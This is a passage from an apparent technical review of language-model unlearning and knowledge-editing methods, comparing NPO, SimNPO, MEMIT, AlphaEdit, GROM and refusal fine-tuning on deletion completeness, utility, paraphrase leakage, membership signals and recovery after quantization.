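No later study appears to have run NPO or refusal fine-tuning on more than a few thousand facts. The largest NPO test seems to be from 2024, when Zhang and colleagues deleted 3,600 TOFU questions. Recent work uses newer models but short lists. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tests NPO, SimNPO and AltPO on Llama 3.2 3B with forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions. Forget quality stayed between 0.919 and 0.999 for all three methods, with no sign of a decline up to 400 questions.

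*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) includes tests on Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger and newer model, with 236 examples. Gradient ascent without a retain set kept a local utility score of 0.86 after five epochs. NPO with a retain set scored 0.92, though it forgot less. These results are much better than those Wang and colleagues reported for gradient ascent, but the forget set was more than a hundred times smaller than Wiki-Latest.

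The number of questions in a forget set can also overstate how much there is to delete. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compares ways to build a forget set without access to the training data. One method produced 4,000 questions about 20 TOFU authors, although the model had learned only 400 question-answer pairs about them. That set's F1 score for agreement with the true facts was 0.195. Checking another set for hallucinated facts cut it from 757 questions to 300 and raised its F1. An operator who generates thousands of extra questions may be training the model to forget facts it never learned.

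### News articles and novels

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) use much longer texts as forget sets: 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles and 1.1 million tokens of Harry Potter. They score two kinds of forgetting. To test verbatim memory, they prompt the model with the start of a passage and measure how closely its continuation matches the original. To test knowledge, they ask questions whose answers appear in the text. They measure utility with the same kind of question about the retain set.

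Batorski and colleagues used MUSE to compare GROM with training methods and left out the editing methods that need triples. All scores below are ROUGE scores out of 100. The results for Who's Harry Potter come from Lee and colleagues, who used the same models and data.

| Method | News: verbatim | News: forget questions | News: retain questions | Books: verbatim | Books: forget questions | Books: retain questions |
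|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 58 | 63 | 54 | 100 | 58 | 67 |
| Retrained model | 21 | 33 | 54 | 14 | 29 | 75 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 5 | 31 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with retain set | 3 | 57 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| SimNPO | 2 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 20 | 21 | 28 | 18 | 56 | 64 |
| GROM | 16 | 24 | 26 | 2 | 37 | 66 |

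GROM nearly eliminated verbatim recall of the novels, although it takes keys from only a sample of their tokens. It kept almost all of the model's knowledge of the fan wiki, whereas SimNPO lost more than a quarter of it. But some knowledge of the novels' plots remained after GROM, with the edited model scoring 37 compared with 29 for a model never trained on the books.

On the news articles, GROM kept much less. The model scored 54 on the retain questions before deletion, 26 after GROM, 28 after gradient difference and 40 after SimNPO. Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals for such scores extend about six points either way, so the gap between GROM and SimNPO is probably real, but the gap between GROM and gradient difference is not meaningful.

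None of the methods separated the two sets of articles well. GROM lost 62% of its score on the forget questions and 51% on the retain questions. Gradient difference lost 50% and 48%, and SimNPO lost 29% and 27%. NPO lost a larger share of its score on the retain questions than on the forget questions. The retrained model lost 47% and 1%. Lee and colleagues divided the articles at random, so both sets cover similar people and events in the same style. A method therefore has to remove particular stories without damaging the model's general ability to recall news.

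Batorski and colleagues' settings may have made GROM's loss worse. They weighted the retain set at 10 for the news articles and 80 for the novels. A higher weight on the articles would probably have preserved more and deleted less, but they published no comparison of different weights for MUSE.

GROM ranks first on both collections, with combined scores of 55.9 on the articles and 76.2 on the novels, compared with SimNPO's 49.8 and 70.8. Half of the combined score measures forgetting, and a third of that half measures privacy. GROM was close to the retrained model on privacy and SimNPO was not. Without the privacy part, SimNPO would lead by 58.0 to 53.3 on the articles and 74.1 to 73.0 on the novels. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the operator needs to hide that the text was ever used for training.

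Who's Harry Potter, a method from 2023, comes close to GROM's result on the articles. But Lee and colleagues' version combines the predictions of two models whenever it generates text, so the operator has to run both, and the original weights still contain everything.

### Hazardous biology

Batorski and colleagues ran WMDP's biology test on Llama 3 8B and measured utility with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

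| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 73% | 65% |
| GROM | 29% | 55% |
| NPO | 27% | 51% |
| SimNPO | 25% | 44% |
| Refusal, ordinary version | 34% | 47% |
| Refusal, preference version | 33% | 44% |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 26% |

GROM has the best balance in this table, but by a small margin. It kept four more points on MMLU than NPO but left two more points of hazardous knowledge, and a slightly weaker NPO run might erase the difference. Refusal training did worse than both methods on each measure. A multiple-choice test may be unfair to refusal training, because teaching a model to say "I don't know" doesn't necessarily change which option it gives the highest probability.

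GROM's ten-point loss on MMLU is also large compared with other work. McKinney and colleagues' Gauss-Newton steps lowered Zephyr 7B's score on the same subject to 30% and its general knowledge score by only about one point. The models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. Batorski and colleagues also left out RMU, the representation-scrambling method that researchers introduced with WMDP.

GROM's retain keys came from general Wikipedia text, which Batorski and colleagues found essential for preserving MMLU scores.

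### Longer texts and repeated requests

Lee and colleagues also tested how the size of the forget set affects utility. They collected more BBC articles and ran gradient ascent, NPO, and versions of both with retain terms on four forget sets ranging from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Utility fell as the forget set grew.

Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO had already destroyed the model within one epoch at 0.8 million tokens, so their scores could not fall further. If each step covered 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in Lee and colleagues' timing runs, an epoch was about 12 steps. Lee and colleagues checked utility once per epoch and stopped when it fell below that of a retrained model, so their first check came too late. With long texts, an operator should check the model every few steps.

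NPO probably collapsed because AdamW largely cancels NPO's built-in slowdown when there is no retain term. Dorna and colleagues add that MUSE and TOFU implement NPO with different formulas, so good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other.

In another test, the 3.3 million tokens were divided into four parts and deleted one after another. Utility again tended to fall with each request. Lee and colleagues conclude that existing methods aren't ready for repeated deletion requests.

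That conclusion now looks too strong. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) repeats the four-part test with NPO and a KL penalty, but calculates the penalty on a larger set of pretraining text instead of MUSE's retain set. Utility held up well through all four requests, so the retain data probably caused part of the decline in the original test. But good utility alone doesn't show that the model forgot each part as thoroughly as before.

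Later requests could also undo earlier ones. If the retain loss restores some of the model's general knowledge of the news, it might bring back deleted articles too. Lee and colleagues tracked only utility in this test, but *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) retests the original forget set as further requests follow. Any operator who deletes in stages should do the same.

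### One large batch or many small ones

An operator can't always delete everything at once. Lee and colleagues give the example of two erasure requests that arrive 31 days apart, each with a 30-day deadline, so the operator has to complete the first before the second arrives. Even when the operator has a complete list of what to delete, it may be better to delete it in parts.

Most evidence on whether to edit facts in one large batch or several smaller ones comes from inserting facts, and the results conflict. MEMIT did best with a single batch in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, but four batches of 1,024 edits beat one of 4,096 in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*.

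The advantage of the smaller batches may reflect the choice of $\lambda$, which the researchers tuned for batches of 1,024 and then used for every size. Dividing a list into batches makes the total edit stronger, just as making separate edits does. If the old keys have a weight of 100 along one direction and the forget set has 400 keys there, a single batch leaves 20% of the output, while four batches of 100 leave about 6%. Lowering $\lambda$ to about 27% of its value would make a single batch leave 6% too. Both approaches equally weaken anything else that uses the direction.

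The results fit this explanation. The batch of 4,096 had the lowest rate of successful edits but preserved neighbouring facts best, as expected from an edit that was too weak. In the tuning runs on Llama 3 8B, raising $\lambda$ from 50,000 to 500,000 likewise reduced successful edits from 98% to 44% and increased preserved neighbours from 73% to 87%. A fair test of batch size would tune $\lambda$ separately for each size.

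This can't be the whole explanation, because EMMET showed the same pattern. EMMET is a variant of MEMIT that requires the matrix to return every new value exactly, so its basic form has no such trade-off. With a larger batch, it has to meet more exact conditions at once, which may force larger changes to the weights.

Exact conditions are also unsuitable for deleting a very long list of facts. If the forget keys span all 6,400 dimensions of GPT-2 XL's key space, the only matrix that returns zero for all of them is the zero matrix, which deletes the layer's entire output. MEMIT avoids this by allowing errors, so it leaves some facts behind.

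Very small batches are risky for a different reason, which is that each batch changes the weights that earlier batches relied on, and MEMIT does nothing to protect the earlier edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* edited Llama 3 8B in batches of 20 and retested all the earlier batches after each new one. The model progressively lost the earlier edits, and new edits became less effective. AlphaEdit protects the keys of earlier edits, and in Suresh and Hariharan's tests some models still accepted most edits after 10,000 edits in batches of 100, though others didn't.

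The evidence therefore favours batches of around a thousand facts or more over dozens of tiny ones, but it doesn't show which size is best. MEMIT can at least run with very large batches, since the experiments in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* go up to 10,000 edits at once. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) recommends testing every editor at several batch sizes while measuring its side effects, but nobody seems to have done this for deletion.

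### Does success at insertion carry over to deletion?

An editing method that reliably inserts thousands of facts may still delete them poorly, because studies of insertion usually set a lower standard. They count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit would meet that standard if it gave the new answer, an end-of-text token, a probability of 0.30 and the old answer, "Toorak", 0.25. But "Toorak" would still appear in about a quarter of sampled answers.

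MEMIT's success rate for inserting facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is above 96%. When Wang and colleagues used it for deletion on Wiki-Latest, 25% to 30% of the facts remained. They counted a fact as remaining if the answer appeared anywhere in ten generated tokens. Their lists of facts were also longer, so the stricter test may not explain the whole gap.

Batorski and colleagues found an even weaker effect with just 50 zsRE facts. On Llama 3.2 3B, the score for predicting the true answer was 32.8% both before deletion and after ROME, 32.3% after MEMIT and 29.6% after AlphaEdit. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 40.4% to 35.2% with MEMIT and didn't fall with ROME. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, ROME wrecked Llama 2 within 40 edits. The effect of the same method can range from almost none to severe damage, depending on the model, the target answer and the settings.

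Stability seems to carry over from editing to deletion. MEMIT changed GPT-J's answers to about 30,000 facts and raised its perplexity only from 4.1 to 4.3. Completeness doesn't carry over in the same way, so an operator can't use an editor's published success rate to estimate how many facts will remain after deletion.

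## Testing whether deleted facts leak

A model that no longer completes "James Gobbo resides in" may still answer "Where was James Gobbo's home?". Most of the scores reported so far come from prompts with the same wording as the deletion, so they don't measure this kind of leak.

### Building a paraphrase test

A paraphrase test asks about each deleted fact in wording that was not used to delete it, so it can't reuse any rewordings from the forget set. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, three language models each wrote three test rewordings per question, none of which appeared in training. On real-world facts, some rewordings produced a correct answer when the original question did not.

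*SAUL* (2026) gives stricter rules for rewording TOFU questions. A rewording must change the sentence structure but keep the meaning, the answer and the type of question, and it can copy no more than three words in a row. Names would need an exception, since "Yago Fernando da Silva" is four words long. The rule about question type also excludes some prompts worth testing, such as "James Gobbo's home was in", which a user could type for the model to complete.

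After unlearning, some kinds of rewording make the correct answer more likely than others do. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares nine kinds of English rewording after SimNPO. One wording beats another if it gives the correct answer to the same question a higher likelihood. Wordings with a modal verb (perhaps "Can you say where James Gobbo lived?") won 68% of their comparisons, those with a subordinate clause won 59%, and changes of sentence modality, such as from a question to a command, won 58%. These win rates rank the wordings but don't show how many facts leaked. The modal-verb wordings had also won 78% before unlearning, so their lead partly reflects how well the model handles such questions in general.

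The operator therefore needs to know how well the original model answers the same rewordings. A simple measure is

$$\text{relative leakage} = \frac{\text{share of rewordings answered correctly after deletion}}{\text{share answered correctly before deletion}}.$$

This baseline can change the result substantially. Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to delete CounterFact facts from GPT-2 XL. Before deletion, the model answered 100% of the questions in their original wording, because the known-fact filter had selected for this, but only 46.3% of the rewordings. After deletion, 19.3% of the facts remained under the original wording and 19.6% under rewordings. These rates are almost the same, but relative to the baselines, leakage was 19.3% for the original wording and 42% for rewordings.

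When a test uses several rewordings per fact, the average leak rate can also hide how many facts leak. Wang and colleagues' CounterFact percentages are consistent with averaging over two rewordings per fact. An average of 19.6% could mean that 19.6% of the facts leaked under both rewordings, or that 39.2% leaked under only one. For a privacy request, the operator should count every fact that leaks under at least one wording. The count should exclude yes/no questions, because a model that has lost the fact will still often guess the right answer.

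Finally, the operator should exclude collapsed models, which leak nothing. A general utility test can miss them. After Li and colleagues used refusal fine-tuning to delete 40 facts about PISTOL's invented contracts, Llama 2 7B stopped answering questions about any contract, including those in the retain set. It would still seem to pass, because it scored only 0.02 on reworded questions about the deleted facts and still handled real-world questions.

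### Why a deletion can miss a rewording

MEMIT takes its key from the end of the subject, so "James Gobbo resides in" and "James Gobbo's home is in" have exactly the same key. If the fact leaks under the second wording, the cause must be the new value, which MEMIT searched for using only the first wording. Later layers may extract something different from that value when the wording changes.

The words before the name in "Where did James Gobbo live?" change the key. To allow for this, MEMIT and ZeroUnlearn (Lin et al.) average each key over several random prefixes. Knowledge washing depends more on the wording because it takes its key from the end of the prompt. The key for the final "in" of "James Gobbo resides in" may differ a lot from the key at the end of a question.

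MEMIT's formula shows how much of an edit carries over to a different key. Let $C = KK^T$ be the summary of the old keys. If the operator edits one fact with key $k$, and a rewording produces key $k'$, then

$$\Delta k' = \tau\,\Delta k, \qquad \tau = \frac{k^TC^{-1}k'}{k^TC^{-1}k}.$$

The inverse gives most weight to directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Suppose the keys have one common direction with an old weight of 100 and one rare direction with an old weight of 0.1. Let $k = (1, 1)$ for the original wording and $k' = (1, 0.5)$ for the rewording. The two keys point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.95), but $\tau$ is only 0.50, so half of the edit fails to reach the rewording.

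AlphaEdit does not use any of the common directions. For a single fact, its version of the ratio is $k^TPk'/k^TPk$, where $P$ keeps only the free directions. If a rewording changes the rare part of the key but preserves the part shared with ordinary text, AlphaEdit should leak more than MEMIT, relative to how much each deletes under the original wording.

The operator can include keys from several wordings in the edit, but this multiplies the work of the value search, and the extra keys use up directions that other facts may need.

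Refusal fine-tuning has a different weakness, which is that a reworded question may not trigger the refusal. Including similar questions in the retain set stops refusals from spreading, but it also forces the model to learn a trigger narrower than the form of a question. That trigger depends on the particular names and perhaps also on the wording. Rewording the forget questions during training should help, as long as the retain questions are reworded too. Otherwise the model could learn to refuse anything with unusual wording.

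### Leakage after editing

Wang and colleagues tested MEMIT and knowledge washing on rewordings of zsRE and CounterFact. The figures in brackets are relative leakage. The figures for knowledge washing on GPT-J with the original wording come from the paper's appendix, which conflicts with its main table.

| Model and dataset | Unedited model, reworded | MEMIT, original wording | MEMIT, reworded | Knowledge washing, original wording | Knowledge washing, reworded |
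|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 67.9% | 4.6% | 7.1% (10%) | 0.5% | 1.4% (2%) |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 46.3% | 19.3% | 19.6% (42%) | 10.9% | 12.7% (28%) |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 69.7% | 5.5% | 2.3% (3%) | 4.5% | 0.4% (1%) |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 50.6% | 20.6% | 26.2% (52%) | 8.6% | 14.9% (29%) |

Knowledge washing leaked less than MEMIT in every row. In three of the four rows, however, the share of facts left under rewordings was 2.5 to 4 times the share left under the original wording, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 times for MEMIT, as one would expect when the key depends on the whole prompt. The exception is GPT-J on zsRE, where both methods left fewer facts under rewordings than under the original wording, for no obvious reason.

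For GPT-J on CounterFact, MEMIT's raw score was also higher on the rewordings than on the original prompts. Therefore, at least 320 of the 5,702 facts passed the test with the original prompt but leaked under a rewording.

Wang and colleagues didn't test any of the training methods this way, and they didn't reword Wiki-Latest. The share of Wiki-Latest facts that remained after each method was therefore measured with only one wording. If Wiki-Latest resembles CounterFact, relative leakage would be considerably higher.

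Lin and colleagues tested newer models with 1,000 CounterFact facts. On Llama 3.2 3B, AlphaEdit's score rose from 1.4% under the original wording to 10.2% under rewordings. The unedited model scored 22.1% and 19.6%, so AlphaEdit had seemed to remove nearly everything but left about half of what the model could give under rewordings. This table shows each score as a share of the unedited model's score on the same wording:

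| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: original | Reworded | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Reworded | Qwen3 4B: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 62% | 74% | 19% | 25% | 5% | 35% |
| AlphaEdit | 6% | 52% | 2% | 13% | 3% | 26% |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0% | 26% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 23% |

On the two Llama models, the gap between the original and reworded scores was larger for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT, as expected from the formula for free directions. On Qwen3, the gap was slightly larger for MEMIT. Even so, AlphaEdit leaked less than MEMIT on all three models, and ZeroUnlearn-GD leaked least. ZeroUnlearn-GD also did the most damage to neighbouring facts on all three, so part of its advantage comes from a stronger edit.

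On Qwen3, anyone judging MEMIT by its original prompts would have missed that a third of what the model could give under rewordings remained.

Lin and colleagues also tested the closed-form version of ZeroUnlearn on Llama 3.2 3B with different numbers of CounterFact facts. As the number rose from 50 to 1,000, the score on the original wording rose from 0.4% to 6.7%, and the score on rewordings rose from 4.6% to 8.5%. Testing only the original wording would therefore have missed nearly all the remaining leakage at 50 facts but detected most of it at 1,000.

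On zsRE, the older editors deleted too little for the leakage comparison to be very informative, though they appear to have almost no extra leakage under rewordings. In Batorski and colleagues' test of 50 facts on Llama 3.2 3B, the unedited model scored 32.8% under the original wording and 32.2% under rewordings. The scores were 32.3% and 31.2% after MEMIT, 29.6% and 29.9% after AlphaEdit, and 27.9% and 27.5% after ZeroUnlearn.

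GROM lowered the scores to 3.5% and 4.2%, a relative leakage of 13%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the relative leakage was 10%. In this test, GROM edited only the matrix that produces the token scores, so it could suppress the answer's words at the output however the user phrased the question. This explains the low leakage but makes the result a poor guide to GROM's usual edits to MLP layers. Batorski and colleagues don't report results on reworded questions for those edits.

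### Leakage after gradient-based unlearning

Li and colleagues used 40 real-world facts to compare editing and training methods under rewording. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings. The scores are ROUGE scores for Llama 2 7B, and the last column shows how much of the drop from the unedited model's score of 0.82 disappeared when the wording changed.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded | Share of the drop undone |
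|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 8% |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 23% |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 33% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.52 | 35% |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 88% |

The table leaves out MEMIT, ROME and gradient ascent, which had destroyed the model. Its figures are based on the assumption that the unedited model would also score 0.82 on the rewordings, which Li and colleagues don't report. GRACE's score of 0.80 on the rewordings supports this assumption. GRACE presumably applies its codebook of edits only to prompts close to the stored ones, so it should score about the same as the unedited model there.

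Rewording the questions undid more of the forgetting from refusal fine-tuning than from gradient difference, which fits the idea that refusals depend on the question's wording. AlphaEdit held up best, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage, because it had also removed the most under the original wording and its ROUGE score can fall when the openings of answers change. These percentages can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' figures because ROUGE counts partial word overlap.

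Li and colleagues report that tailored refusals, which name the subject of each question, reduced leakage from AlphaEdit and WISE when questions were reworded. The same kind of refusal made MEMIT more damaging in their tests, so an operator should check how much utility the model retains before adopting it.

Facts learned by fine-tuning on a single wording, like PISTOL's contracts, are a weak test of paraphrase leakage. After gradient difference on 40 facts, Llama 2 scored 0.22 under the original wording and only 0.09 under rewordings, which seems to be the opposite of leakage. But the model had evidently learned the contracts in one wording and often couldn't answer in another. GRACE, which again serves as a rough baseline, deleted nothing under the original wording, with a score of 1.00, yet scored only 0.22 under rewordings. Relative to that 0.22, about 40% remained after gradient difference.

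There is little useful evidence on NPO. In Lin and colleagues' test with 50 CounterFact facts, whole-model NPO scored 18.2% under rewordings, slightly more than under the original wording. But NPO had deleted so little that the test provides almost no evidence about whether a thorough NPO run would leak. The zsRE results have the same problem, since NPO scored about 30% on both wordings.

*RWKU* (2024) is a harder test, with 3,268 fill-in-the-blank prompts, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts about 200 famous people. The adversarial prompts are designed to get around the deletion. *RWKU* used several open models to filter out questions about facts that the models didn't know.

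Lin and colleagues report results on three RWKU difficulty levels, which presumably correspond to these three types of prompt. At the hardest level, whole-model NPO lowered the score only from 39.1% to 37.7%, a smaller drop than at the easiest level. ZeroUnlearn lowered it to 34.0% and AlphaEdit to 37.5%. With standard deviations of two to five points, these differences could easily be noise. Again, none of the usable models had lost enough of the facts for a good test of leakage. The unedited model's score and standard deviation are identical at the second and third levels, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

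A fair comparison would train NPO and refusal models until they gave only, say, 5% of the known facts under the original wording, then test them on the same rewordings as an editor that also gave 5%. None of these studies did this.

### Reversed and multi-step questions

A reversed question, such as "Who lived in Toorak?", starts from the answer. The subject is now Toorak, whose key was not part of MEMIT's edit, so the edit can affect the answer only if Toorak's key overlaps with Gobbo's. NPO and gradient ascent have a similar limitation, since they make "Toorak" less likely after a question about Gobbo but don't directly make "James Gobbo" less likely after a question about Toorak. The operator could add the reversed triple to the forget set, but many people have lived in Toorak, and making the model return an empty answer about its residents would affect all of them.

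A multi-step question uses the deleted fact as a step toward another answer. For example, if the deleted fact is that James Gobbo lived in Toorak, the model can still use it to answer "In which city did James Gobbo live?", because Toorak is in Melbourne. A method that suppresses the word "Toorak" near the output may not prevent this, since the earlier layers can still carry the fact and "Melbourne" is a different word. An edit at the subject is more likely to prevent it, unless the model also learned directly that Gobbo lived in Melbourne.

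These predictions are based on how the methods work, and the studies compared here don't test them. Lin and colleagues used MQuAKE, a dataset designed for multi-step questions, but split its chains into single-step questions to avoid the complications of reasoning. They also don't report RWKU results separately for each kind of adversarial prompt.

An operator can build such a test from the forget set. A reversed question is useful only if the original model answers it with the person in the forget set. For a multi-step question, the original model must get the final answer right, and the edited model must still get the second step right, such as placing Toorak in Melbourne. Without the second condition, damage to general knowledge would look like successful deletion.

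### Signs that a text was in the training data

An attacker can sometimes tell that a model was trained on a text even if the model never reproduces any of it. In a *membership test*, the attacker compares the probability the model assigns to the text with the probabilities it assigns to similar texts that were not in its training data. MUSE turns this comparison into a score that is zero for a model retrained without the forget set. A strongly negative score means the model still assigns the text unusually high probability, while a strongly positive score means the probability is now unusually low. An attacker can infer from either that the model was once trained on the text.

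On MUSE News, Batorski and colleagues measured −98.7 for the original model, 108.9 for NPO, 108.1 for gradient difference, 72.9 for SimNPO and −3.8 for GROM. The training methods pushed the deleted articles far below the level of unseen ones. On the Harry Potter novels, the original model scored −56.3, NPO −31.2, SimNPO −19.8 and GROM −0.2. NPO and SimNPO scored zero on verbatim recall of the novels, so a test of the model's output alone would have missed this remaining signal.

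GROM clearly leads on this measure. SimNPO's score on the news articles is surprising, because it ranked first in Dorna and colleagues' TOFU comparison when the ranking included privacy. A good privacy result on one dataset evidently doesn't always carry over to another.

Deleting a fact can leave a signal that reveals it. Suppose an attacker has a list of Melbourne suburbs and checks the probability the model assigns to each one as James Gobbo's home. If gradient ascent has made "Toorak" far less likely than every other suburb, the attacker can infer that it is probably the right answer. Empty answers and refusals can also reveal who is on the deletion list, if the model answers the same question normally for comparable people. The operator can test for these leaks by comparing the edited model's answers about people on the list with its answers about similar people whose details it never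 learned.

### Recovery after rounding the weights

Rounding a model's weights to four bits, a form of *quantization*, leaves only 16 possible values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.08 to 0.08, neighbouring values are about 0.011 apart. A weight that unlearning moves by 0.0005 then has only about a 5% chance of rounding to a different value. Rounding can therefore undo much of an unlearning run that made small changes to many weights.

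Batorski and colleagues measured verbatim recall on MUSE before and after such rounding:

| Model | News: full precision | News: 4-bit | Books: full precision | Books: 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 45.8 | 99.6 | 94.5 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 19.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 38.7 | 0.0 | 72.5 |
| GROM | 15.7 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

SimNPO had seemed to remove almost all verbatim recall, but after rounding, recall returned to 84% of the rounded original model's level on the news articles and 77% on the novels. The unlearned model's score on questions about the novels rose from 0 to 34.0, compared with 36.2 for the rounded original. On the news articles, its membership score fell from 72.9 to −99.8, the same as the rounded original's.

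Batorski and colleagues write that rounding lowered utility for every method, but in their table SimNPO's utility rises from 39.7 to 47.4 on the news articles and from 48.3 to 52.4 on the novels. This is further evidence that rounding undid the training, since it reversed the damage to utility as well as the forgetting.

Rounding didn't restore GROM's verbatim recall of the deleted texts, and GROM's score on questions about them fell slightly. But rounding reduced GROM's utility more than the original model's. GROM's score on the retained fan wiki fell by 31%, from 65.6 to 45.1, while the original model's fell by 24%.

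The rounding test supports the conclusion that GROM's edit is large enough to survive rounding, but it doesn't show that GROM removes the content instead of hiding it, as Batorski and colleagues conclude. An edit that strongly suppresses certain words in late layers could survive just as well while earlier layers still carried the content. They tested only one training method, so the result doesn't show how NPO, gradient difference or refusal fine-tuning would compare. They also didn't round any of the models edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. An operator who plans to release a rounded version should run all the leakage tests on that version as well.

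A model that passes all these tests may still contain detectable traces of the deleted facts in its internal vectors. Shankar and colleagues conclude that passing current benchmarks doesn't prove that an attacker can't recover the facts.
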